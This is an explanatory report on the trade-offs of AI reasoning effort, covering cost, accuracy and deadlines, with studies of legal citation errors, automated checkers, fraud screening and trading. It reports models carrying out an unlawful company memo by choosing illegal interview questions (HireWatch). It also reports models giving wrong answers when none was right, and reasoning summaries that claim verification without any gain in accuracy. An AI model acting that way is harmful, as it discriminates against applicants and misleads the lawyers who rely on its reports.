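Moon's main comparison shows how a break-even price can mislead. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 with high effort requested explicitly and again with no effort specified. High is the default, so the two requests should be equivalent according to Anthropic's documentation. Yet the explicit request cost about one cent more per call and scored 1.3 points higher, giving a break-even price of $0.78 for a choice that shouldn't change anything. The uncertainty range for the accuracy difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 4.7 points better. At the favourable end, the break-even price would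 be $0.22. At the other end, no error would be costly enough to justify the extra cent. An operator should calculate the break-even price at both ends of the range before acting on it.

Other ways of comparing models can leave out the cost of an error. *Cost-of-Pass* proposes comparing them by the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which is roughly the cost per attempt divided by the accuracy. By that measure Terra, at 2.5 cents per correct answer, beats Fable, at 21.6 cents, whether a mistake costs a dollar or a million. Zellinger and Thomson also object that the measure assumes a model will eventually answer correctly if it tries often enough, when a model that fails a question may keep failing it.

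Average scores can mislead in a similar way. On *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $8.51 per task and GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.15, yet Luna reached 93% of the leading model's mean score. A mean score doesn't show how many more of Luna's answers were unusable. If Luna gave five more unusable answers per hundred tasks than Sol, Sol would be worth its higher price once each unusable answer cost more than $167.

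### When the cheaper model costs more

The added cost in the rule has to come from measured bills, because the model with the lower listed price can cost more to use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks, including mathematics, science questions, programming and open-ended chat. This reversal occurred in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). The paper's May 2026 revision covers 12 sets of tasks, including some for agents, and puts the share at 32%.

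Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a listed price 78% below GPT-5.2's, but running all nine sets of tasks cost $643 on Gemini and $527 on GPT-5.2. The difference came mostly from reasoning tokens. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 reasoning tokens and Gemini more than 11,000, so Gemini's answer cost 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without reasoning tokens, they found 70% fewer reversals, where the model with the lower listed price costs more to run.

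The gap varied greatly between tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, although its listed price was lower. A bank that switched models because of a lower listed price could therefore pay more and get more errors, with no savings to weigh against them.

Costs also vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues found that the same model could use up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one attempt at a question as on another. In Moon's test, Fable 5's median cost was 10 cents per problem, but one problem cost $1.99. A few expensive queries can account for much of the bill, so a pilot with only a few files may badly underestimate the total.

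### When answers arrive too late

A price per minute is accurate only if each extra minute of waiting does about the same harm. With a hard deadline, such as the few seconds a bank has to approve a card payment, a delay may do no harm until the deadline passes and then make the answer worthless.

In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) studied the problem with simulated laboratory decisions. Claude Haiku 5.5 had to accept or reject a sample, and the system automatically rejected the sample if the answer came too late. The researchers knew the probability that each sample was good, so they could calculate exactly what each answer was worth. They collected answers to 1,200 decisions with reasoning off and with reasoning on at low effort, then checked which would have met a 2.1-second deadline.

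About 45% of the reasoning answers arrived in time. On average, they scored 0.05 higher than automatic rejection, on a scale where accepting a good sample is worth 1. The late answers would have scored 0.25 higher. Nearly all the answers that arrived in time had used no reasoning tokens, because the model can skip reasoning even when the option is on. The deadline therefore removed most of the cases in which reasoning would have helped.

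An operator who measures accuracy and speed separately would miss that late answers can be worth more. Suppose half of a model's answers arrive on time, and an answer is worth $20 on average. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of $10 per query. But if the on-time answers are worth $5 each and the late ones $35, the operator gets only $2.50 per query. In the experiment, the same multiplication gave about twice the value that reasoning delivered. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more, about three times as much as on-time ones.

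Deadlines also affect how much it is worth paying for speed. Barazandeh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 with normal output and with faster output at twice the token price. With a 2.1-second deadline, faster output was worth the extra cost once a good sample was worth about 12 cents. With a 60-second deadline, nearly all the normal answers arrived in time, and by the same calculation a good sample would have to be worth about $2.80.

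A model that meets a deadline in testing can miss it when the server is busy. When the researchers raised simultaneous requests to a small model on one graphics processor from 8 to 56, the share of reasoning answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79% to 1.4%.

The decisions were artificial and most of the deadlines were very short, so the exact figures won't apply to a law firm with a week to file a document. They matter more for systems that must act within seconds or minutes. Operators of those systems should test them under realistic load and score what the system does, including when the model misses the deadline.

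### Estimating the price of an error

Zellinger and Thomson show how to estimate a price of error using medical diagnosis. They multiply the cost of a malpractice suit by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to one:

1. A suit costs about $500,000, based on a mean payout of $485,348.
2. A doctor faces a 7.4% chance of a claim each year, or one every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is about one suit per 100,000 diagnoses.
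3. About two thirds of suits follow a genuine error, and the researchers assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong.
4. The chance that an error leads to a suit is therefore (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100, or about 1 in 1,500.
5. The price of error is $500,000 ÷ 1,500, or about $333.

The paper also describes the estimate as "about $1,000", so it is best to treat it as a rough order of magnitude. It depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If one diagnosis in 20 were wrong instead of one in 100, the same number of suits would be spread over five times as many errors, and the price would fall to $67.

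A law firm could follow the same steps with negligence claims, and a lender could start from its losses on bad loans. Both would need to add costs that never reach a court, such as staff time, refunds and lost clients. The malpractice figure excludes these costs and any harm to patients who don't sue.

Human review lowers the price because reviewers catch some errors before they do damage. If reviewers catch a share *d* of errors and repairing each one costs *R*, then:

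price of error = (1 − d) × loss + d × R

Suppose an undetected error in a contract costs $5,000 and a detected one costs $50 to repair. Without review, the average cost of an error is $5,000. It falls to $545 if reviewers catch 90% of errors, and to about $100 if they catch 99%. That $100 is still well above the $10 threshold in the earlier example, but too low to justify a step with a threshold of $140.

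However, *d* can change with the effort setting. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs checking time against the cost of missing an error. The reviewer checks less as the model improves, so the share of documents that go out with an error stays about the same until the model is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. A better model therefore mostly saves time. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, reducing the model's error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per document. At the mean US wage, that time is worth about $6.40, which would pay for a lot of extra reasoning.

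This assumes that the reviewer knows the model's error rate. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer is misinformed by having one AI model check short briefs, each with nine figures drawn from company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The test did not involve human reviewers, but the risk seems real for them too. If a bank lowered the model's effort setting without telling its loan officers, the model would make more errors but the officers would check no more than before. They would catch the same share of errors, so if errors doubled, the number they missed would double too.

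### Where average cost misleads

The rule uses the average cost of an error, and a few very large losses can dominate that average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors cost a firm $100 each and the remaining one costs $5 million. The average is about $5,100, but a firm that looked at its last 50 errors would probably see only the small ones and estimate the average at $100. Even the correct average may be too low for a small firm that a $5 million loss would bankrupt. It could reasonably pay more than the average to reduce the risk, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

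The value of extra reasoning also depends on which errors it prevents. If it prevents only the $100 mistakes, the firm should use $100 in the rule, however large the average is. Ordinary test scores don't show which errors are prevented. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on scoring models when errors have different costs, proves that two systems can score identically on standard measures of accuracy and confidence even though one makes its most confident mistakes on the questions where errors cost more.

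Errors can also share a cause. If a lender processes 10,000 files with a 4% error rate and the errors are independent, it can expect about 400 wrong files, and the total will rarely be far from that. If there is instead a 4% chance that the cheaper setting misreads a requirement that applies to every file, the expected number of errors is still 400, but the lender will have either none or 10,000. The decision rule treats the two cases as equal, although 10,000 wrongful refusals could lead to a regulator's investigation that 400 scattered ones would not. Errors with a common cause may be easier to find and correct in bulk, if someone notices them in time.

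The party that saves compute may not be the one harmed by the error. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of error by what the deploying organisation would pay to avoid one. Suppose an exam board can lower its error rate from 6% to 4% by spending 20 cents more per script, which gives a break-even price of $10 per error. If one in 20 wrongly marked students appeals, and each appeal costs the board $100, the average error costs the board only $5, so it saves money by keeping the cheaper setting. But if each wrong grade costs the student $2,000, the extra 20 cents would prevent an average of $40 of harm per script. The board's accounts would not include that harm, and whether it is fair to leave it with the student is a separate question.

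## What happens to legal work when a model reasons less?

Courts publish their rulings on lawyers who file false citations, so some of the harm from AI errors in law is publicly documented. The rulings don't show whether more reasoning would have prevented an error, and only a few experiments have varied how much a model reasons on legal or similar work. In these, more reasoning often helped a little but sometimes made the result worse. Procedures such as a required check of every date and citation seem to be a more dependable way to reduce errors.

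### False citations in court

A language model can cite a case that does not exist, with a plausible name, court and page number. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned them in 2023, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

Penalties can go beyond a fine. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge found that a California attorney had relied on fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The judge ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs and barred him from continuing to represent the plaintiffs in the case, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

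Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database misses false citations that nobody noticed. Most cases involve people representing themselves. A British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

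The number of new cases seems to be falling, though the latest figures are probably too low. Charlotin counts 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, and mainly credits better models and tools for the decline. However, many decisions enter the database late. It held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and now holds about 940 from before 2026.

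Newer models haven't always made fewer citation errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from around 25% with the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release in 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. These tests end in late 2025, so Charlotin could still be right about the models of 2026.

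Confirming that a cited case exists isn't enough. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters Charlotin had listed by mid-October, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

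### What lawyers must verify

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, its 2024 guidance on generative AI, gives lawyers some discretion over how much to check a model's output, depending on the tool and the task. But before they submit anything to a court, they must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors. The opinion interprets the association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, but each state sets its own binding rules.

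Some states are now writing the duty into those rules:

- A 2026 change to one southern state's court rules requires filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports.
- The Supreme Court of Texas gave preliminary approval in June 2026 to a rule under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.
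- The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. It had not adopted the change when Demir wrote in October.

Answers from specialist legal tools still need checking. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that leading legal research products, which search a database before answering, gave false information on 17% to 33% of queries. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings whose author admitted taking points from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

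These duties apply at every effort setting, so even a firm that pays for the highest level has to read the cases it cites. Choosing the lowest level saves money only if the firm's lawyers don't then spend longer finding and fixing errors.

### When an automated checker runs out of steps

A firm could give some of the checking to another model. Liu and colleagues tested this on excerpts from legal briefs in which they had planted errors, such as non-existent cases, altered quotations and wrong page numbers. They also included AI-written case summaries, many of them wrong. An agent running GPT-5, with access to legal databases and up to 30 steps per excerpt, caught 84.4% of the errors. GPT-5 without the tools caught 58.2%.

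The step limit directly capped computation and caused the agent to miss some errors. The agent reached the limit on 29.5% of excerpts. Of the missed errors that the researchers examined, 36.7% occurred because the agent ran out of steps before it had verified the citation. With a higher limit, the agent would probably catch some of these. Avoiding repeated searches would probably also help, since the agent repeated a citation lookup in 39.7% of excerpts.

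Other errors need better data instead of more reasoning. The agent caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, because page numbers for many cases are available only in paid databases. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were actually wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's agent software, was right about 76.1% of its flags but caught just 62.8% of the errors. A firm using either one would still need a lawyer to read the citations, including those the checker passed.

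### More effort or a better procedure?

*Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) reports the most direct test of how reasoning effort affects legal work. It uses Harvey LAB, a set of 1,251 legal matters published by the legal AI company Harvey. In each matter, an agent reads a file of documents and produces finished work, such as a memo. An automated judge marks the work against a list of criteria, typically 57, covering the facts, dates, legal rules and recommendations it should contain.

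Geng and Liu varied reasoning effort on ten hard matters with a total of 545 criteria. GPT-5.5 did better at high effort than at medium, but got worse at xhigh. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high, and only max gave a slight further gain. Average accuracy rose with effort overall, but the best level varied by matter. On a few matters, accuracy at the highest level was less than half that at medium, which Geng and Liu attribute to extra reasoning that entrenched a wrong approach. With only ten matters, chance may explain some of these reversals.

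Changing the procedure helped more consistently. Geng and Liu ran their framework, Parthenon, on all 1,251 matters at medium effort. It leaves the model unchanged but gives the agent a work plan for the type of matter and programs that check dates, amounts, citations and required sections before the agent can finish.

| Model | Criteria met, without → with Parthenon | Matters with every criterion met | Cost per matter with Parthenon |
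|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.2% → 82.0% | 1.1% → 3.4% | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% → 89.9% | 3.8% → 11.0% | $1.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% → 90.2% | 11.8% → 12.0% | $0.81 |

GPT-5.4 mini with the checks did slightly better than GPT-5.5 without them, at less than half the cost. The checks even reduced the cost of GPT-5.5, from an estimated $1.51 per matter to $1.29, because the agent wrote less.

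A law firm might see a smaller gain than the benchmark shows. Parthenon contains 1,251 work plans, as many as there are matters in the benchmark. Geng and Liu removed case-specific answers from the plans, but the plans may still suit these matters better than a firm's new ones. The gains from effort and from procedure also come from different sets of matters, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

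### What a lawyer's time does to the sum

Geng and Liu compared Sonnet's cost of 81 cents per matter with an estimated $4,399 for a human lawyer. They assumed that a lawyer would need 3, 10 or 20 hours, depending on the matter's complexity, and charge $349 an hour. Nobody timed lawyers on these matters or measured their accuracy. The 81 cents also excludes charges for cached input and, more importantly, the lawyer's review. Sonnet's work fell short on at least one criterion in 1,101 of the 1,251 matters, so a lawyer would still have to find and fix the gaps.

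Under the break-even rule, the cost of compute is minor here. With Parthenon, GPT-5.5 costs 63 cents more per matter than GPT-5.4 mini and meets 7.9 percentage points more of the criteria. Matters have about 60 criteria on average, so GPT-5.5 misses 4.7 fewer per matter. It is worth the extra money if each miss costs more than 13 cents, which a lawyer at $349 an hour charges for less than two seconds' work. Sonnet costs less than GPT-5.5 and is slightly more accurate, so it is an even better buy.

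If a lawyer spends an hour reviewing Sonnet's 81-cent draft, the total comes to about $350. Halving the compute bill would save about 40 cents, or four seconds of the lawyer's time. A firm that lowers the model's effort loses money if the lawyer has to correct even one more small error per matter. The saving could still matter for a task that no lawyer reviews, such as sorting a million documents by type, where compute makes up most of the cost.

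### Citing sources from memory

More reasoning seems to reduce invented references. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis tested this in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026). They gave GPT-5.5 no search tool and asked it for 20 relevant scholarly references for each of 1,000 research papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Software then looked for each reference in four bibliographic sources.

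The share of references that the software could verify rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the rest were partial matches. The verified share rose in every field, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points. The software can fail to find a real publication, so a reference without a match isn't necessarily invented.

Something similar probably happens when a model cites cases from memory, so low effort is a poor choice for that task. The size of the gain may differ for court decisions, which have a different citation format and which models may reproduce more or less accurately than research papers. Even at high effort, about three of every 20 references remained unverified. A database lookup is a better safeguard against non-existent cases than any effort setting, and it costs very little. The experiment didn't test whether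 a reference supports the claim it is cited for, which is the harder problem in court filings.

Mobini and colleagues also studied GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning. At high effort, these summaries more often mentioned checking titles, authors and whether references existed. But at a given effort level, lists whose summaries mentioned more checking were no more accurate. A lawyer shouldn't take a model's statement that it has verified a citation as evidence that the citation is sound, particularly if the model couldn't look it up.

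### When none of the authorities fits

If a legal database doesn't contain a suitable case, a model searching it should report that it found nothing, but it may offer the closest match instead. Demir tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions built from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites an earlier case and asks which of five holdings, or court decisions on a point of law, the passage is citing. Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 questions, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

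The test included four decision models and six generative models, which write text. These are the results for five of the ten:

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

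Jev made the fewest wrong picks of the ten models, but it also rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a correct answer. Each of these rejections in a law firm would mean that someone had to look for a case the system had already found. The generative models rarely rejected such questions, but they picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the questions that had no correct one.

The generative models ran at their lowest reasoning setting above none, except GPT-4o mini, which has no such setting. The results therefore can't show whether higher effort would make the models more cautious. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made the older models they tested worse at abstaining, so higher effort isn't an obvious remedy.

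Requiring two models to agree did help. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option, and sent the other questions to a person. In 1,000 questions, that means:

- Gemini alone gives 184 wrong citations and sends 30 questions to a person unnecessarily.
- With the agreement rule, there are 94 wrong citations and 127 unnecessary reviews.

The second model used only about 1% more compute. The rule prevents 90 wrong citations but adds 97 extra reviews, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation harms the firm more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary review. That seems likely for anything that could end up in a filing. But 94 wrong citations in 1,000 is still far too many to file the work unread, and the benefit depends on how often the right authority is missing. Demir set that share at 31%, but it could be much lower or higher in practice.

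### When the model follows an unlawful policy

More reasoning can also make a model carry out a bad instruction more fully. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) asked models to choose 25 interview questions from a bank of 200. Fifty of these, such as "Are you pregnant?", are unlawful to ask job applicants under US federal law. It measured the illegal selection rate (ISR), the share of chosen questions that are unlawful. A refusal counts as zero, the same as 25 lawful choices.

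In one condition, the model also received a company policy memo that required interviewers to assess personal matters such as health. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning in three models and found these rates with the memo:

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

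A model that picked at random would have an ISR of about 25%, so Gemini was mostly choosing the questions that the memo called for. The increases from minimal to low reasoning were statistically clear for Gemini and Qwen3. Sonnet's increase was not, and the researchers also had to change its temperature, which controls how random the output is, when they turned reasoning on.

More reasoning didn't always increase violations. Without a memo, all three models had violation rates near zero at every reasoning level. When the memo came from a hiring manager instead, Gemini's average rate fell from 51.1% with minimal reasoning to 34.4% with high reasoning, though not consistently across trials. More reasoning seems to have made the models more likely to follow an official-looking policy.

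A reminder of the law had a much larger effect. With reasoning kept to a minimum, an instruction of about 93 tokens that named the relevant statutes cut Gemini's average ISR across four kinds of pressure from 36.9% to 1.2%. HR professionals showed the same pattern, with an ISR of 11.6% when they received the policy memo and 1.9% when they also received the instruction.

Several newer models in the study did better without extra reasoning. GPT-5.4's ISR was only 0.6% when an insurer demanded applicants' health information in a memo. Companies using older models could add the instruction first, then test whether reasoning helps or hurts under their own policies.

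### Which legal tasks can use less reasoning?

The case for lower effort depends on how serious an error would be and how easily someone would catch it. The suggestions in this table follow from the evidence so far, though nobody has tested all five tasks at different effort levels.

| Task | What an error can cause | How someone can catch it | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract a date from one document | Anything from a typo to a missed deadline | Compare it with the source passage | Low effort, with the passage shown |
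| Confirm that a case exists | A sanction for a fabricated citation | Look it up in a database | A lookup, with little or no reasoning |
| Decide whether a case supports a point | A misleading argument | Read the case | Higher effort or two models, then a lawyer |
| Find the relevant authority | A missed precedent | Repeat the search | Higher effort and several searches |
| Advise a client | A lost claim or a bad settlement | Have an expert redo the analysis | Higher effort and a lawyer's review |

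Extracting one date from one letter is easy to check, even when the date is important. Extracting every relevant date from a large file is harder to check, because a reviewer can't compare a missing date with its source. In Geng and Liu's tests of GPT-5.5 without Parthenon, missing facts and wrong or missing numbers and dates made up about 40% of all failures. Low effort therefore makes sense for single, clearly located items but not for a full chronology of a dispute. If the date starts a legal deadline, ordinary software should calculate the deadline from the relevant rule and a court calendar.

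Searching for legal authority has the same problem with omissions. A lawyer can read every case the model found and still not know about the decisive one it missed. Lower effort makes this more likely because the model tends to run fewer searches.

The search also has to return the right version of the law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) describes a Thai woman who claimed a social security payment after her sister died. The court rejected her claim in 2014 because the statute then in force did not count siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model working from the amended text wrongly concluded that the woman should receive the money in this case. More reasoning about the wrong text would probably not have corrected the mistake.

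Search tools raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models tested on these Thai questions and lowered those of the other six. When the researchers gave 13 models the current text of an amended law instead of the version in force at the time, scores fell by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. For repealed laws, where the current text contained nothing to cite, they fell by 0.79. A firm should therefore check that its database covers the right dates before it spends more on reasoning.

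Advice is the hardest of these tasks to check. Whether a client should accept a settlement depends on the facts, the law, the likely outcome at trial and the client's tolerance for risk. A client who accepts too little may never find out. A reviewing lawyer can look up each citation and date but has to work through the reasoning to check the judgement.

Higher effort is a sensible default for legal advice because the extra compute costs little compared with the lawyer's time. But long reasoning doesn't show that the advice is right. Demir cites research on legal case comparisons in which reasoning models used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. Unusually long reasoning may instead signal that the question is difficult and that a lawyer should look at it more closely.

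## How do accuracy, cost and speed trade off in finance?

Some financial decisions have to be made in under a second, while others can take days, so the right amount of reasoning varies. A bank that screens card payments needs quick answers and few false alarms, and long reasoning can delay the answers and cause more false alarms. Credit decisions, company analysis and personal advice usually leave time for more reasoning. But few published tests show whether more reasoning improves the answers, and in the clearest one, on stock trading, it didn't reliably help.

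| Task | Time usually available | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud screening | Under a second to a few seconds | Lets a theft through or blocks an honest payment |
| Trading | Fractions of a second to overnight | Loses money, sometimes at once |
| Credit decisions | Seconds to weeks | Refuses someone who would have repaid, or lends to someone who can't |
| Analysis of company filings | Minutes to days | Puts a wrong figure into a valuation |
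| Personal advice | Seconds to days | Costs a client savings or extra tax, often unnoticed |

### When a late answer counts as a wrong one

If a model hasn't answered by the deadline, a payment system has to approve or decline the payment without the model's answer. Suppose a bank screens a million payments, 0.1% of them fraudulent, and 2% of the model's answers arrive too late. If the bank approves the late cases automatically, about 20 of the 1,000 frauds go through unchecked. If it declines them, it blocks about 19,980 honest payments. A slower setting has to improve accuracy enough to outweigh the harm from late answers. The late cases may also be the ones where reasoning helps most, as in the deadline experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues.

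Reasoning can add more than a minute to an answer. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict how people would answer survey questions. Turning reasoning on raised its accuracy from 32.9% to 36.0%, but increased the average time per answer from 7 seconds to 103. The servers were working through 277,500 questions, so a lightly loaded server would probably respond faster, though a bank's servers may also be heavily loaded at busy times.

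### Fast decision models

A decision model avoids most of this delay because it doesn't write out its answer. Duan and colleagues compared 25 configurations of decision models and text-writing models on 11,257 questions from ten fields. Jev, the decision model that made the fewest wrong picks in Demir's legal test, took less than a second on average, even with long inputs. SII-Decision-27B, which the researchers built from an open language model, took about 0.2 seconds on short inputs.

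The best decision models were nearly as accurate overall as the best text-writing models. SII-Decision-27B scored 79.2% and Jev 78.4%, compared with 80.9% for GPT-6 Luna, the most accurate model in the test. But in medicine, finance and law, the best decision model was three to six percentage points less accurate than the best text-writing model. With the same gap on a lender's 10,000 credit files, the decision model would get 300 to 600 more wrong.

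Luna came first or second in all three fields with reasoning off, so reasoning doesn't explain the gap. Duan and colleagues found that decision models do worse when a question needs specialist knowledge and better when the evidence is in the text supplied. A lender might therefore use a decision model to check whether a payslip matches the income on an application, and a more knowledgeable model for a question about tax rules.

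Jev's probabilities also need care. On the benchmark's ordinary questions, Jev's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than any text-writing model's did. Duan and colleagues also gave it 100 problems in which chance decided the outcome and the exact odds were known. On average, the most likely outcome had a true probability of 36%, but Jev gave it 89%. Fraud screening resembles these problems, since the details of a payment rarely prove that it is fraudulent. If a bank blocks every payment that Jev gives an 80% probability of fraud, it could block many that are probably honest. It would do better to set the threshold using past payments whose outcomes it knows.

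Fast decisions can also slow down a longer job. When Duan and colleagues let Jev choose each step for a customer service agent, the typical case took 161 seconds instead of 267. But the agent completed only 66.1% of cases, down from 77.6%, and the time by which 95% of cases had finished rose from 696 to 816 seconds. Wrong steps led to repeated lookups and retries. The cases involved shops and airlines, but a bank agent that handles disputed payments could have the same problem.

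### Screening a million payments

Fraud is rare, so false alarms can cost more than the compute. The same million payments include 1,000 frauds and 999,000 honest payments. Suppose a quick setting costs $200 in compute, a setting with more reasoning costs $1,000, and both catch 800 of the frauds. Suppose also that each false alarm costs the bank $5 in staff time and lost business. The table shows what happens if the extra reasoning slightly lowers the false positive rate or raises it by the same amount.

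| | Quick setting | More reasoning, fewer false alarms | More reasoning, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Honest payments flagged | 9,990 | 8,991 | 10,989 |
| Cost of false alarms | $49,950 | $44,955 | $54,945 |
| Compute | $200 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $50,150 | $45,955 | $55,945 |

A change of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate is worth about $5,000, roughly six times the $800 difference in compute cost. The extra reasoning pays for itself if it prevents 160 false alarms, a reduction of 0.016 points, so a bank that switches to the quick setting loses money if the rate rises by more than that.

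The share of frauds caught matters relatively little here. Raising it by one percentage point catches ten more fraudulent payments, while lowering the false positive rate by one point wrongly flags 9,990 fewer legitimate payments. Even if each missed fraud cost $500, catching those ten would save only $5,000.

In some tests by Chegini and colleagues, more reasoning made detection worse when false alarms had to be rare, so the bank can't assume that it will help. A pilot on 10,000 honest payments would be too small to settle the question. If it found a false-alarm rate of 1%, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points, too wide to tell the three columns apart.

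Compute can be a significant cost, however. If a model wrote 1,000 reasoning tokens for every payment at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, it would cost $40,000, and the model would have to clear 8,000 of the 9,990 false alarms to recover that cost. Reviewing only the 10,790 payments the quick setting had flagged would cost about $430, which clearing 87 false alarms would cover. This works only if the bank can hold those payments while the model reasons and the model doesn't also clear many of the real frauds.

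### More reasoning in stock trading

*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested whether more reasoning leads to better trades. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, three inexpensive models scored the prospects of the same 100 heavily traded US stocks over the next five days. A fixed program then bought the ten highest-scoring stocks, bet against the ten lowest, and deducted 0.1% of the amount bought or sold as a trading cost. The researchers ran this test with price data, with news, and with news that had company names and other identifying details removed, changing only the reasoning level in each case.

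The first nine comparisons were between low reasoning and the lowest level available, which was none for DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna and minimal for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None showed a reliable gain in returns. The largest estimate was a gain of 0.06% of the portfolio per day, but its uncertainty range ran from a loss of 0.07% to a gain of 0.20%. The ranges are so wide that reasoning could have helped or hurt returns by an amount that matters to an investor.

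In one follow-up test, Chen and Wang did find clear harm from low reasoning. They ran DeepSeek three times on 48 of the dates, using news without company names. Low reasoning reduced returns by 0.09% a day compared with no reasoning, or about $900 a day on a $1 million portfolio. Maximum reasoning didn't beat no reasoning either. The provider charged $415 for the whole study, which made more than 800,000 stock predictions, so an investment firm could easily afford the reasoning but would have no good evidence that it improved trades.

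In three runs of that follow-up with GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning appeared to add 0.06% a day in the first, then subtract 0.07% in the second and 0.02% in the third. A firm that stopped after the first run might have switched to the higher setting for no good reason.

With ordinary news, reasoning reduced the number of Gemini's responses that failed the format checks from 54 to 14 out of 964. But returns didn't improve, so a firm that measured only how often its system ran without errors would have overestimated the benefit of reasoning.

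These results provide little evidence about what a lot of reasoning might do for GPT or Gemini. At its low setting, GPT used only about 90 reasoning tokens per request, and each request covered 25 stocks. DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 per request over its three reasoning levels, so its results are more informative. The test also covers just one year, and 13 of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison lost money on average. The data may have held too little useful information for any amount of reasoning to help.

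The models in this test also had plenty of time. In faster trading, the price can move before a model finishes. Chen and Wang cite a simulation by Cheng and colleagues in which traders had to accept somewhat worse decisions to act sooner.

### Reading company filings

An analyst reading an annual report can usually wait for a better answer, but there is little evidence on whether more reasoning effort produces one. Most finance benchmarks compare different models, each at a single setting, and few vary the effort on one model.

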